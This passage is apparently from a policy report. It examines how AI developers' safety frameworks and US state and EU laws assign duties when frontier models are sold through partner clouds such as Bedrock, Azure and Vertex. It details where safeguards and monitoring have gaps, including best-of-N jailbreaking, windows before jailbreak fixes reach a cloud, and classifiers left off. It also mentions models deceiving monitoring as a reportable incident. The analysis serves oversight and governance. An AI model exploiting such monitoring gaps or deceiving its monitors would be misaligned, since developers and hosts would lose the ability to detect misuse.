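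The test case barely applies to Cohere's framework, which has no capability threshold for the model to cross. Cohere argues that research on catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, is still too immature to support such thresholds. It considers a new model acceptable if tests show no significant regression from earlier versions. A large increase in dangerous ability would therefore trigger no special duty, whether the model is offered on Cohere's own service or another company's.

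### xAI and Mistral: sales through several clouds

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has a newer framework, effective 30 June 2026. It borrows much of its vocabulary from European rules. xAI (2026) will go ahead with "the making available on the market" of a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. In ordinary English this easily covers a sale through another company's cloud, because the phrase does not depend on who runs the service or signs up the customer. xAI would have to assess the model in the test case.

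The framework is less helpful about what happens after the sale. xAI lists three safeguards that it deploys "into our models":

- safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests;
- system prompts, standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's request;
- filters, which are classifiers for subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

System prompts and filters work on a partner's cloud only if the service includes them, and xAI does not specify who must ensure this. xAI promises to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, so it could plan for this problem, but it gives no rule for solving it.

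xAI's emergency plans have a similar limitation. If someone is using an xAI system to cause serious harm, xAI may revoke the user's account or shut the system down, but it would probably need the host's help to do either on another company's cloud. The framework mentions "downstream providers", companies that build xAI's models into their own products or services, only as a source of incident reports.

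xAI does not list a new cloud partner among the events that may prompt a fresh evaluation, though it does list a material change in the grounds for accepting a model's risks. It promises to protect model weights with encryption and access controls, but does not say whether these cover a partner's copy. It also promises to document its risk assessments, but does not promise to publish them.

Mistral, a French developer that also sells through several clouds, is not among the twelve companies with published frameworks on METR's December 2025 list, and it is not known to have published one since. If Amazon or Microsoft hosts a Mistral model without heavily fine-tuning it, no published frontier safety framework assigns any of the four duties to Mistral or the host. Both may still have duties under the law or their contract.

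### Meta: different tests for different kinds of release

Meta keeps some models on its own services and has released the weights of others, so its current framework, version 2, gives more attention than most to the method of release. Meta introduced it on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* (2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes internal deployment, limited deployment, controlled deployment (to a small percentage of a product's users), closed release and open release. A sale through a partner cloud fits best under closed release, since customers can use the model but can't download it.

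On that reading, Meta would have to publish a preparedness report, which covers a model's risks, test results and safeguards. Meta promises a report for "each closed or open" release of a frontier model, whether or not the release is "major". It promises to publish "in a timely manner", which leaves it some flexibility on timing.

Meta chooses its tests based on what an attacker could do. For a closed deployment, it considers attackers who can send requests through an API and try jailbreaks. If customers can fine-tune the model, it also considers attackers who retrain it. Moving a model to a partner's cloud would therefore call for harder tests if the partner offered fine-tuning and Meta's own service did not.

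This approach could miss the difference between a host that monitors its customers closely and one that hardly monitors them, because an attacker sends both the same requests. Meta's rules on cyberattacks partly address this problem. Meta re-tests models above its threshold with the safeguards "available for the given deployment scenario", such as classifiers, identity checks and abuse monitoring, so it could not fairly count a classifier that the host did not run. However, Meta's promise to monitor for malicious cyber use covers "our products", which most naturally means services that Meta runs.

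Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* is similarly specific about where people would use the model, finding the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That conclusion would not automatically hold on another company's cloud. Meta promises to update a report when a model gets "more affordances", meaning that users can do more with it, as when a closed model becomes an open one. A partner service with the same features but weaker monitoring might not add affordances, but it could still be a change that "materially alters" the earlier risk assessment, which also requires an update.

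### Open weights: no operator to bind

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files for anyone to download. Meta planned to do this with Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026). Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without a Meta account and without sending Meta any records. A licence can impose conditions, but the developer is unlikely to find out who breaks them.

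The duties to assess the model and report publicly still work under Meta's framework, because Meta can meet both before or at release. The assessment is more demanding when Meta is considering an open release, because Meta then trains the model further on the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. Protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose once Meta publishes them.

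Deployment safeguards are the hardest duty to meet when a model's weights are released, because only safeguards built into the weights remain, and someone with the files can try to train them away. Meta gives an example of the standard it might apply to a model with high biological risk. The model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of adversarial attacks. Meeting this standard gives some assurance about a service whose operator can also block users and patch jailbreaks, but much less about a model that an attacker can retrain.

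Meta accepts that its tests for open releases must consider attackers of this kind, and it may raise the standard when the release method adds risk. It would therefore struggle to justify publishing the weights of a model that reached its High threshold before safeguards. This is a realistic problem, since Meta found elevated risks in the original Muse Spark before applying safeguards.

A partner cloud leaves the developer much more control, even under a vague framework. The host is a single known company, and the developer can bind it by contract, send it a better classifier and perhaps make it withdraw the model. Cohere has an intermediate level of control over its private installations, because it knows its customer and can supply updates but can't watch how the customer uses the model.

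Cloud companies can host open-weight models too. Mistral released its Medium 3.5 model with open weights under a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*. A cloud company that offers such a model can screen prompts and suspend abusive customers, but suspended customers can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

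## Legal definitions of deployment and the companies' compliance documents

Developers can define deployment however they like in a voluntary framework, and several don't define it at all. California, New York and Illinois now define it by law in almost identical words, and their definition covers sales through a partner cloud much more clearly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies do. EU law also covers these sales, using terms from product law. The state laws are weaker on safeguards, because they require a large developer to publish and follow a framework but let the developer decide which safeguards it includes and where they apply.

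### California's definition

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties and the civil penalties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

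Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment.

In a sale through Bedrock, the developer delivers the model to AWS, and AWS then opens it to customers. The delivery already meets the definition, because AWS is a third party that receives the model in order to copy and run it. The definition therefore applies whether opening the model to customers is the developer's act or AWS's, which was unclear under Anthropic's phrase "when we publicly deploy a model".

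If a developer argued that AWS was only a conduit, the second step would probably be enough. A bank that uses the model on Bedrock is also a third party, and the definition does not require the developer to supply the bank directly or contract with it. The legislature also told courts to read the act liberally in line with its purposes.

On a literal reading, deployment happens when the developer delivers the model to AWS, which may be weeks before the launch. The developer could reply that AWS can't yet use a model it is still installing, or that early access is for evaluation. That is persuasive for a test installation. The deployment date matters only if the developer hands over the model and publishes nothing until sales begin.

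SB 53's exception covers outside testers and a cloud company whose machines the developer rents for training. It does not cover a preview whose customers mainly use the model for their own work. A single customer is "a third party", so even a small, private release can be deployment. Giving vetted cyber defenders access to a model for real security work would therefore count. A developer might call a preview an evaluation, much as Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a way to gather feedback. SB 53 does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's matters, but the word "primary" makes it hard to argue that a preview is an evaluation once anyone can sign up and pay.

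### Whether the cloud company has duties too

The duties in SB 53 fall on companies that train frontier models. New York uses the same definition of a frontier developer. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the definition excludes companies that only host or license other developers' models.

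The word "only" matters because the large cloud companies also develop models. If Amazon trained a model above the computing threshold, it would be a frontier developer. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model", and the text does not limit this to the developer's own models. Under a literal reading, Amazon would then have to publish a report on GPT-6 Astra when it made the model available on Bedrock.

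The legislature probably didn't intend this. A large developer's report must summarise the assessments it made under its own framework, which applies to its own models, so Amazon would have no assessment of Astra to summarise. The more sensible reading is that OpenAI, which trained the model, must file the report.

### The duty to follow a published framework

California law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments and cybersecurity. The law does not set the thresholds or require any particular safeguard. A developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

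The effect on a partner cloud depends on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised to run classifiers on every channel, leaving them off Bedrock would be a violation. If it promised them only on its own API, doing so would be lawful. If the framework mentions no channel, the attorney general would have to argue from its general wording, and a court would decide the kind of question that the voluntary frameworks leave to company committees.

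The definition of "deploy" affects what a framework must contain, because the framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy". Providing a model to AWS is deployment, so a framework that required review only before launches on the developer's own products would be incomplete. The developer still decides what the review should conclude.

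The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights". This could mean the weights of a model that has not gone on sale, in which case the requirement would end at launch. But SB 53 defines "model weight" separately, which suggests that "unreleased" describes the weights rather than the model. On that reading, Astra's weights, including AWS's copy, are still unreleased unless delivery to AWS counts as a release. The law does not specify whose machines the framework must cover, so a developer could try to describe only the security of its own.

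The transparency report is due before or at the time of deployment. It must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. It need not list the cloud platforms that offer the model. A report is required only for a new model or a "substantially modified version", so OpenAI did not need a second one when the same Astra model later reached Bedrock. It is less clear whether a version with different safeguards, such as Daybreak Blue, counts as substantially modified. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the answer depends partly on the developer's own criteria.

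Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer claimed to monitor all outside use of a model but nobody monitored its use on Bedrock, the claim could be illegal even if the lack of monitoring was not.

Some of SB 53's incident rules fit a developer's own services better than deployment through a cloud partner. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. One type of incident is theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and theft from a partner's data centre would count. Another is a model using deception to get round the controls or monitoring "of its frontier developer". AWS does the monitoring on Bedrock, so an incident in which a model deceived AWS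 might not count. The developer may also learn of an incident only if AWS tells it, and SB 53 does not require AWS to do so. AWS could report the incident directly to the state through the channel open to the public.

A contract with a cloud company does not excuse a developer from SB 53's requirements. A conflicting contract overrides the law only if it is with a federal government entity.

### New York and Illinois

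The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amends the RAISE Act, repeats California's definition of "deploy" and its exception, as does the codified version, *Section 1420* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds one word to the exception, "researching," so access for researching the model does not count as deployment either. This would cover a university studying how Claude behaves, but not one using Claude to study proteins, because the research has to be about the model.

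All three laws therefore treat delivery to a cloud company, and access for its customers, in the same way. Their timing differs:

| Law | Takes effect | Framework duty begins | Time to report a critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 72 hours |

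Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates for Illinois. The act sets no later date for transparency reports, so developers probably have to publish them from January 2027.

New York's legislature first passed a much stronger law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model and making it "foreseeably available" to others, which would easily cover a cloud company's customers. The act required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

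Under that wording, a developer that let a cloud company sell a dangerous model without monitoring could have broken the law, regardless of the commitments in its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. The amended act drops the duty to implement safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It instead requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

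The amendment removed one limit that favoured developers selling through partners. The earlier text required cybersecurity protections for models "within the large developer's control", which arguably excluded a model copy that only AWS could access. The amended act instead uses California's phrase about unreleased weights.

The New York State Senate came closest to regulating the cloud host. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the penalty clause applies to "any person" who does these things without a current filing. AWS operates the models on Bedrock, so it could conceivably face a penalty if a developer had not filed. But AWS would have the better argument against a penalty, because the clause refers to filings that the section requires only from large frontier developers.

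New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and consider further publication requirements. It could, for example, ask developers to say which clouds a model runs on and who monitors it there. California has no comparable rulemaking power. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes an annual review that covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but not the definition of "deploy".

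From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in the US according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor examines whether the developer has followed its framework, and must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor checking a promise about safeguards on Bedrock could therefore ask for the developer's contract with AWS. The requirement does not explicitly cover access to a cloud company's own systems, so the auditor might see what AWS agreed to do but be unable to check whether AWS did it. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

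### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act bases these duties on "making available on the market" rather than on the word "deploy". The phrase means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. A developer that supplies a model to a cloud company to sell in the EU has supplied it for distribution, so it has made the model available even before a customer sends a prompt.

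An explanatory recital in the EU AI Act lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as possible ways to place a general-purpose AI model on the market. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models give more examples, including offering a model through a cloud computing service and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure.

The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Hosting someone else's model does not normally make a cloud company its provider. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Microsoft's rule on testing models that it heavily fine-tunes uses the same fraction, and probably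 comes from the guidelines.

The EU also requires more than compliance with a company's own framework. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties are not limited to services that the provider runs itself. If a model were sold mainly on Bedrock, a description of the classifiers on the provider's own API would hardly show that the provider had mitigated the model's risks. But the act does not require a classifier on each channel, and a provider could rely on other measures if they were good enough.

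Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for safeguards suited to the model's release and distribution strategy, which would include distribution through a partner cloud. It also calls for providers to tell downstream companies how to report serious incidents. The security measures continue until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they still apply after a partner receives a copy. Under the chapter, providers report mainly to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or mitigate the risks.

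### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. The document uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model and its thresholds for catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but not its definition of "deploy".

OpenAI applies its SB 53 compliance document to models that it "has deployed externally" and, in some cases, to internal deployment. Deployment under SB 53 requires a third party, so OpenAI is using the word more broadly than the law does, as it also does in its Preparedness Framework. The models it describes as deployed "externally" are roughly those that count as deployed under SB 53. The document names no cloud partner, but because OpenAI wrote it to comply with SB 53, it would be hard to argue that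 it doesn't cover a model on Bedrock.

The document bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. Together with SB 53, this rule becomes an enforceable limit on handing models to cloud companies, although OpenAI judges what risk is acceptable.

The safeguards are harder to apply to a partner's service. OpenAI promises to take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", in line with the EU Code, but does not explain how safeguards would differ between its own API and Bedrock. The problem is greatest for harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI considers monitoring after deployment a better protection against many of these risks than testing beforehand, and it would need AWS's help to do that monitoring on Bedrock.

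Other passages also focus on OpenAI's own services. OpenAI may update a model's report if the model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase the risk, but it does not mention integration into another company's systems. It gives these conditions only as an example, so added risk from a partner's service could still warrant an update. OpenAI's sources of information about incidents include employees, users, regulators and the press, along with a review of "on- or off-platform activity". Cloud partners could report problems through some of these channels, but OpenAI does not list them as a source.

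The security section covers "unreleased model weights", as SB 53 requires, and includes physical protection of "hosting infrastructure". That phrase could describe an AWS data centre or one that OpenAI uses directly, and OpenAI does not say which it means.

### Anthropic's separate compliance documents

Anthropic also handles some of its legal compliance outside its main framework. In the current Responsible Scaling Policy, it explains that the policy may meet some regulatory requirements but is not meant to be comprehensive, and that separate documents will cover the rest. In the first footnote, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and addresses statutory definitions like California's in "separate compliance frameworks".

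The footnote does not mention deployment, but someone who reads only the RSP will also miss SB 53's definition of it. Suppose Anthropic offers a new model to 40 companies through a partner cloud. A reader of the RSP could conclude that the model is not "publicly deployed" and that a Risk Report on it might be months away or never come. Under SB 53, however, this offering counts as deployment, so Anthropic must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it makes the model available.

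The reader could also misjudge which risks Anthropic has to address. Unlike the RSP's thresholds, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

It is somewhat unclear which of a company's documents California can enforce. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both fit that definition, so the attorney general could argue that breaking a promise in either is a violation. The argument is weak against OpenAI, which has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its frontier AI framework. It is slightly stronger against Anthropic because the RSP "may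 serve some regulatory requirements", although the footnote's reference to separate frameworks weakens it.

The compliance framework therefore matters more than the RSP for the safeguards on Claude in a partner cloud. If Anthropic promised in that framework to run its classifiers on Vertex AI, California could penalise it for failing to do so. If the promise appeared only in the RSP, it might not be enforceable, although a misleading statement about it could still be penalised.

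### A model sold only through a partner cloud

The test case has the clearest answers yet when the developer is large and the model exceeds the legal computing thresholds. The table assumes that all the state duties are in force, as they will be from January 2028.

| Duty | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | The developer must follow the assessment process in its framework and review the results before deciding to deploy | The provider must evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks |
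| Apply deployment safeguards | The developer must apply whatever its framework promises for this service | The provider must mitigate the risks, by means it can largely choose |
| Secure the weights | The framework must describe protection for unreleased weights, probably including the partner's copy | The provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Report publicly | The developer must publish a transparency report by the time of deployment | The Code's full report goes to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed |

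Public reporting is where the voluntary frameworks are weakest and the state laws are strongest. Under the state laws, a developer can't delay its report by having a partner launch the model, or avoid it by calling the sale a preview. The laws don't specify who must run the safeguards. None of them requires the cloud company to screen prompts for the developer, and a framework that doesn't assign that job to anyone could still meet the states' requirement to describe an approach to mitigation. EU law gives a regulator firmer grounds to object, because the provider must reduce the risk.

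The result also depends on the developer's size. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trained an equally dangerous model would not need a framework under any of the three state laws. It would still have to publish a report listing its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions. The report would not have to mention dangerous capabilities, and California's civil penalties would not apply if the company failed to publish the report.

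## How safeguards are applied on Bedrock, Azure and Vertex

Frameworks and laws leave most choices about safeguards on a partner cloud to the developer, so a reader who wants to know what protects a particular service has to compare the developers' safety reports with the cloud companies' documents on filters and data. Together, these documents are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's blocking classifiers run on Bedrock, Azure and Vertex. There is weaker evidence that anyone can spot misuse spread over many requests on those clouds. Microsoft runs its own filters on OpenAI's models on Azure, but the automated checks on OpenAI's models on Bedrock are mostly unknown.

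### Anthropic's account of ASL-3 on partner clouds

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. The third-party environments criterion was in force at the time, so Anthropic had to explain how the protections would work on a partner's systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the misuse side in a few lines of a table:

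- Real-time classifiers are "consistent across environments".
- Access controls, which determine who can use the model with fewer restrictions, are uniform.
- The bug bounty, which pays people for reporting jailbreaks, and the monitoring of forums and black markets do not depend on the environment.
- Offline monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks cover all environments, "with some technical implementation differences".

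The entry on real-time classifiers matters most. Anthropic's classifiers are language models that block a narrow range of harmful information, which at launch covered only biological weapons. "Consistent" could mean that every cloud runs the same classifier, or only that the results are similar. On either reading, a classifier should apply when someone asks Claude on Bedrock for help with a biological weapon.

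Offline monitoring is slower and more thorough than real-time classifiers. It can't stop an answer, but it can find jailbreaks the classifiers missed and show how often this happens. Anthropic described it as subject to "retention and privacy constraints", and these constraints were tight on Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reported that for every Claude model up to Opus 4.8, customers' data stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw it. Offline monitoring of Opus 4 on Bedrock must therefore have happened inside AWS's systems, with AWS either acting on the results or passing Anthropic something less than the prompts. This arrangement is compatible with "technical implementation differences", but the phrase could cover anything from a minor software change to a much weaker check.

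That uncertainty also affects trusted users. Anthropic lets vetted organisations, such as those doing legitimate biology, bypass some classifier actions, and it relies on continued monitoring to catch abuse of the exemption. Uniform access controls suggest that Bedrock customers go through the same vetting as customers of Anthropic's API. But Anthropic relies more on monitoring once a customer is exempt, and it said that monitoring differed between environments.

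The public can't see the evidence behind these entries, so readers have to take the claim about partner clouds on trust. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the longer companion document, addresses each ASL-3 criterion in turn. For third-party environments, Anthropic said it had documented the matter internally but would not share it "for confidentiality reasons". It also withheld the details of its threat models. The secrecy is understandable in both cases.

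Under version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced, Anthropic described how it would check that the claim stayed true. It would keep an inventory of its deployed models across surfaces and assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response on each. The Responsible Scaling Officer would consider the same factors before Anthropic offered an existing model on a new surface or added a form of access such as fine-tuning. A new cloud can sensibly be read as a new surface, so a launch there called for this review. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

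Anthropic wrote that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" to protect the model weights from theft. Its examples include multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing. The word "must" suggests a contractual obligation, though Anthropic did not describe how it checks that partners comply.

### Fixing a jailbreak on a partner's service

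The safeguards report also describes how Anthropic can respond quickly to a new jailbreak. Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations of the reported attack, then trains a new classifier on them. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%.

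Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but putting it into production could take days. On Bedrock, putting a classifier into production presumably depends on AWS, so Anthropic couldn't install a finished fix there by itself.

Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work across a whole subject would usually be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. It did not break this estimate down by cloud, which would be useful because fixes may reach some clouds later than others. Suppose a new jailbreak of this kind appears every 20 days. If Anthropic takes two days to block it on its own API, attackers have a working jailbreak there 10% of the time. If the fix takes five days to reach a partner's cloud, they have one there 25% of the time, even though both services end up running the same classifier.

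If an outage disables the output classifiers, the service can either return an error or keep answering without them. Anthropic considered a period of unscreened answers somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak, but expected unscreened periods to be rare. On a cloud operated by AWS or Google, that company would probably notice the failure first, and the software it runs would determine whether the service returns an error or keeps answering.

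### Keeping prompts for 30 days

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring platforms to keep records of how people use its most capable models. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and the corresponding Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. Prompts and outputs are kept for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Anthropic applies these policies on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on its own services.

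Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Each version may look like an ordinary failed request. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless until someone compares many requests. In April 2026, two months before the new rule, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The report probably contributed to the rule.

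If Anthropic is right that detecting these attacks requires stored data, its earlier monitoring must have missed some of them wherever no one stored that data. This problem extended beyond partner clouds to Anthropic's own API, where some customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic didn't store their prompts and outputs. The May 2025 claim that offline monitoring covered all environments could still have been true, because a monitor can examine one request at a time. But monitoring of that kind couldn't have protected as well against attacks that appear only as patterns across requests.

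The documents seem to conflict over where retained data goes, mostly because AWS changed its data-sharing rules between June and late October. In June, according to InfoQ, AWS told customers that if they opted into retention, their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary". By late October, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that retained data stays in AWS, and Google Cloud customers that it stays in Google Cloud.

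On Bedrock, AWS now does the human review of flagged conversations, but it is unclear whether its reviewers follow the same rules as Anthropic's or how much they tell Anthropic about what they find. Anthropic says that none of its own staff can read retained conversations by default. When an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. The same rules apply to Claude Platform on AWS.

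### Customers who keep no records

Many businesses objected to the 30-day rule. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule made the best models hard to use with sensitive information. Anthropic now lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications. The arrangement is temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for example after misuse.

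Anthropic states that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all of this traffic. A classifier should therefore still screen a request for help with a weapon, but the exception removes stored records and the review of them. This reopens the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close, although Anthropic limits the exception to customers it considers eligible, who are presumably less likely than an unknown new customer to be running an extortion campaign.

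Anthropic plans to replace the exception with a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the plan covers Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry, and that controls are equivalent whether customers buy directly or through a cloud partner. Customers can also choose fully automated review, so that no person reads their data.

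This could make monitoring more uniform across the clouds. But if the customer is the attacker, they might be able to delete the evidence, because they control the storage. Selecting customers carefully would reduce that risk, and so would designing the system to raise an alarm when records go missing.

A developer can also learn about misuse without seeing prompts. For customers of its own API with zero data retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which it uses to enforce its usage policy. A record that an account triggered the biology classifier 40 times in a day would be enough to prompt an investigation. AWS says it doesn't share content with developers, but such a count is arguably not content. It is not known whether AWS passes these results to Anthropic, so it is also unclear how much information Anthropic has for enforcing its policy on Bedrock.

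### A channel with the classifiers off

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows that a general statement about classifiers can have a large exception. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

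These platforms are not partner clouds, so the case is not evidence that the classifiers were off on Bedrock or Vertex AI. It also doesn't strictly contradict the May 2025 report's promise of consistency on partners' systems and "product surfaces". Contractors are not ordinary customers, and outside vendors had vetted them. But Anthropic had much more control over this traffic than over Bedrock's, and the classifiers were still off for eleven months. Whether this was an oversight or a decision, it is a good reason to want separate evidence for each channel.

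Anthropic's disclosure of the gap counts in its favour. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Since it disclosed this gap, Anthropic would probably also disclose a similar one on a partner's cloud if it knew about it, but it might not know if it can't see the traffic on that service.

### Two sets of filters on Claude in Vertex AI

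Google's documentation supports Anthropic's account more than any other cloud company's does. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter that Google applies to requests for all the Anthropic models it hosts. This filter is separate from the trust and safety filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, likewise says that its generally released models "ship with safeguards", including classifiers.

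Google doesn't specify which harms Anthropic's filters cover, so the biological weapons classifier may not be among them. But Google's page makes it much less likely that trained refusals are Claude's only safeguard on Vertex AI.

Google's own filter scans customers' inputs for images of child sexual abuse. It does not check text or the model's output. When it blocks a request, Google returns a message marked as prohibited content, so the customer's software can distinguish Google's block from a refusal by Claude.

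Anthropic says it detects such images "on our first-party services". It matches uploads against known images and uses classifiers to find new ones, and in the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for these cases. This is a different problem from the catastrophic risks in safety frameworks, but it is a useful example of a host building a safeguard that the developer describes as running on its own services. Google has built one for the same models on its cloud, which Anthropic's page does not mention.

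### OpenAI's models on Azure

On Azure, Microsoft integrates OpenAI's models with its own guardrails and abuse detection models, according to its transparency note for the Azure OpenAI service. The guardrails, formerly called content filters, check both prompts and responses. According to a Microsoft FAQ from December 2025, a prompt that breaks the rules produces an error, and a response that breaks them is returned marked as filtered. Filtering and abuse monitoring still apply when customers connect the models to their own data, according to the same FAQ.

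In the same FAQ, Microsoft tells customers that Azure runs "the same models as OpenAI". Together, the two statements mean that OpenAI's test results only partly carry over to Azure. Its measurements of how often a model refuses should hold, since refusals come from the weights. Its measurements of its own classifiers are little help in judging Azure, which uses Microsoft's filters instead. Those filters may be better or worse than OpenAI's, and they may target different harms. For example, a filter that catches hate speech well may still miss a request about growing a pathogen.

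Azure customers can also change some of the protection, as Microsoft describes Azure OpenAI as a product with configurable safety systems. Customers must keep the mitigations Microsoft requires if they want it to defend them against copyright claims over the model's output. This gives ordinary businesses a reason to leave the filters on, but a customer who wants to misuse the model won't care about that legal defense. It therefore matters a lot how far customers can weaken the filters and whether Microsoft must approve the change first.

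The model list in Microsoft's transparency note goes up to the GPT-5 series and doesn't include Astra. The general description covers OpenAI's models on the service, so the same arrangement probably applies to newer ones. But for a model that OpenAI rates Critical for cyber capability, it would be important to know whether OpenAI's own cyber classifiers also run on Azure, or only Microsoft's guardrails.

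### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

When its models became generally available on AWS, OpenAI emphasised that customers could use them with the controls "their teams already trust". Amazon lists such controls, including access management, private network connections, encryption, guardrails and activity logs. These help a customer such as a bank control its own staff and software, but they do much less to stop a customer who wants to misuse the model, because the customer manages the controls.

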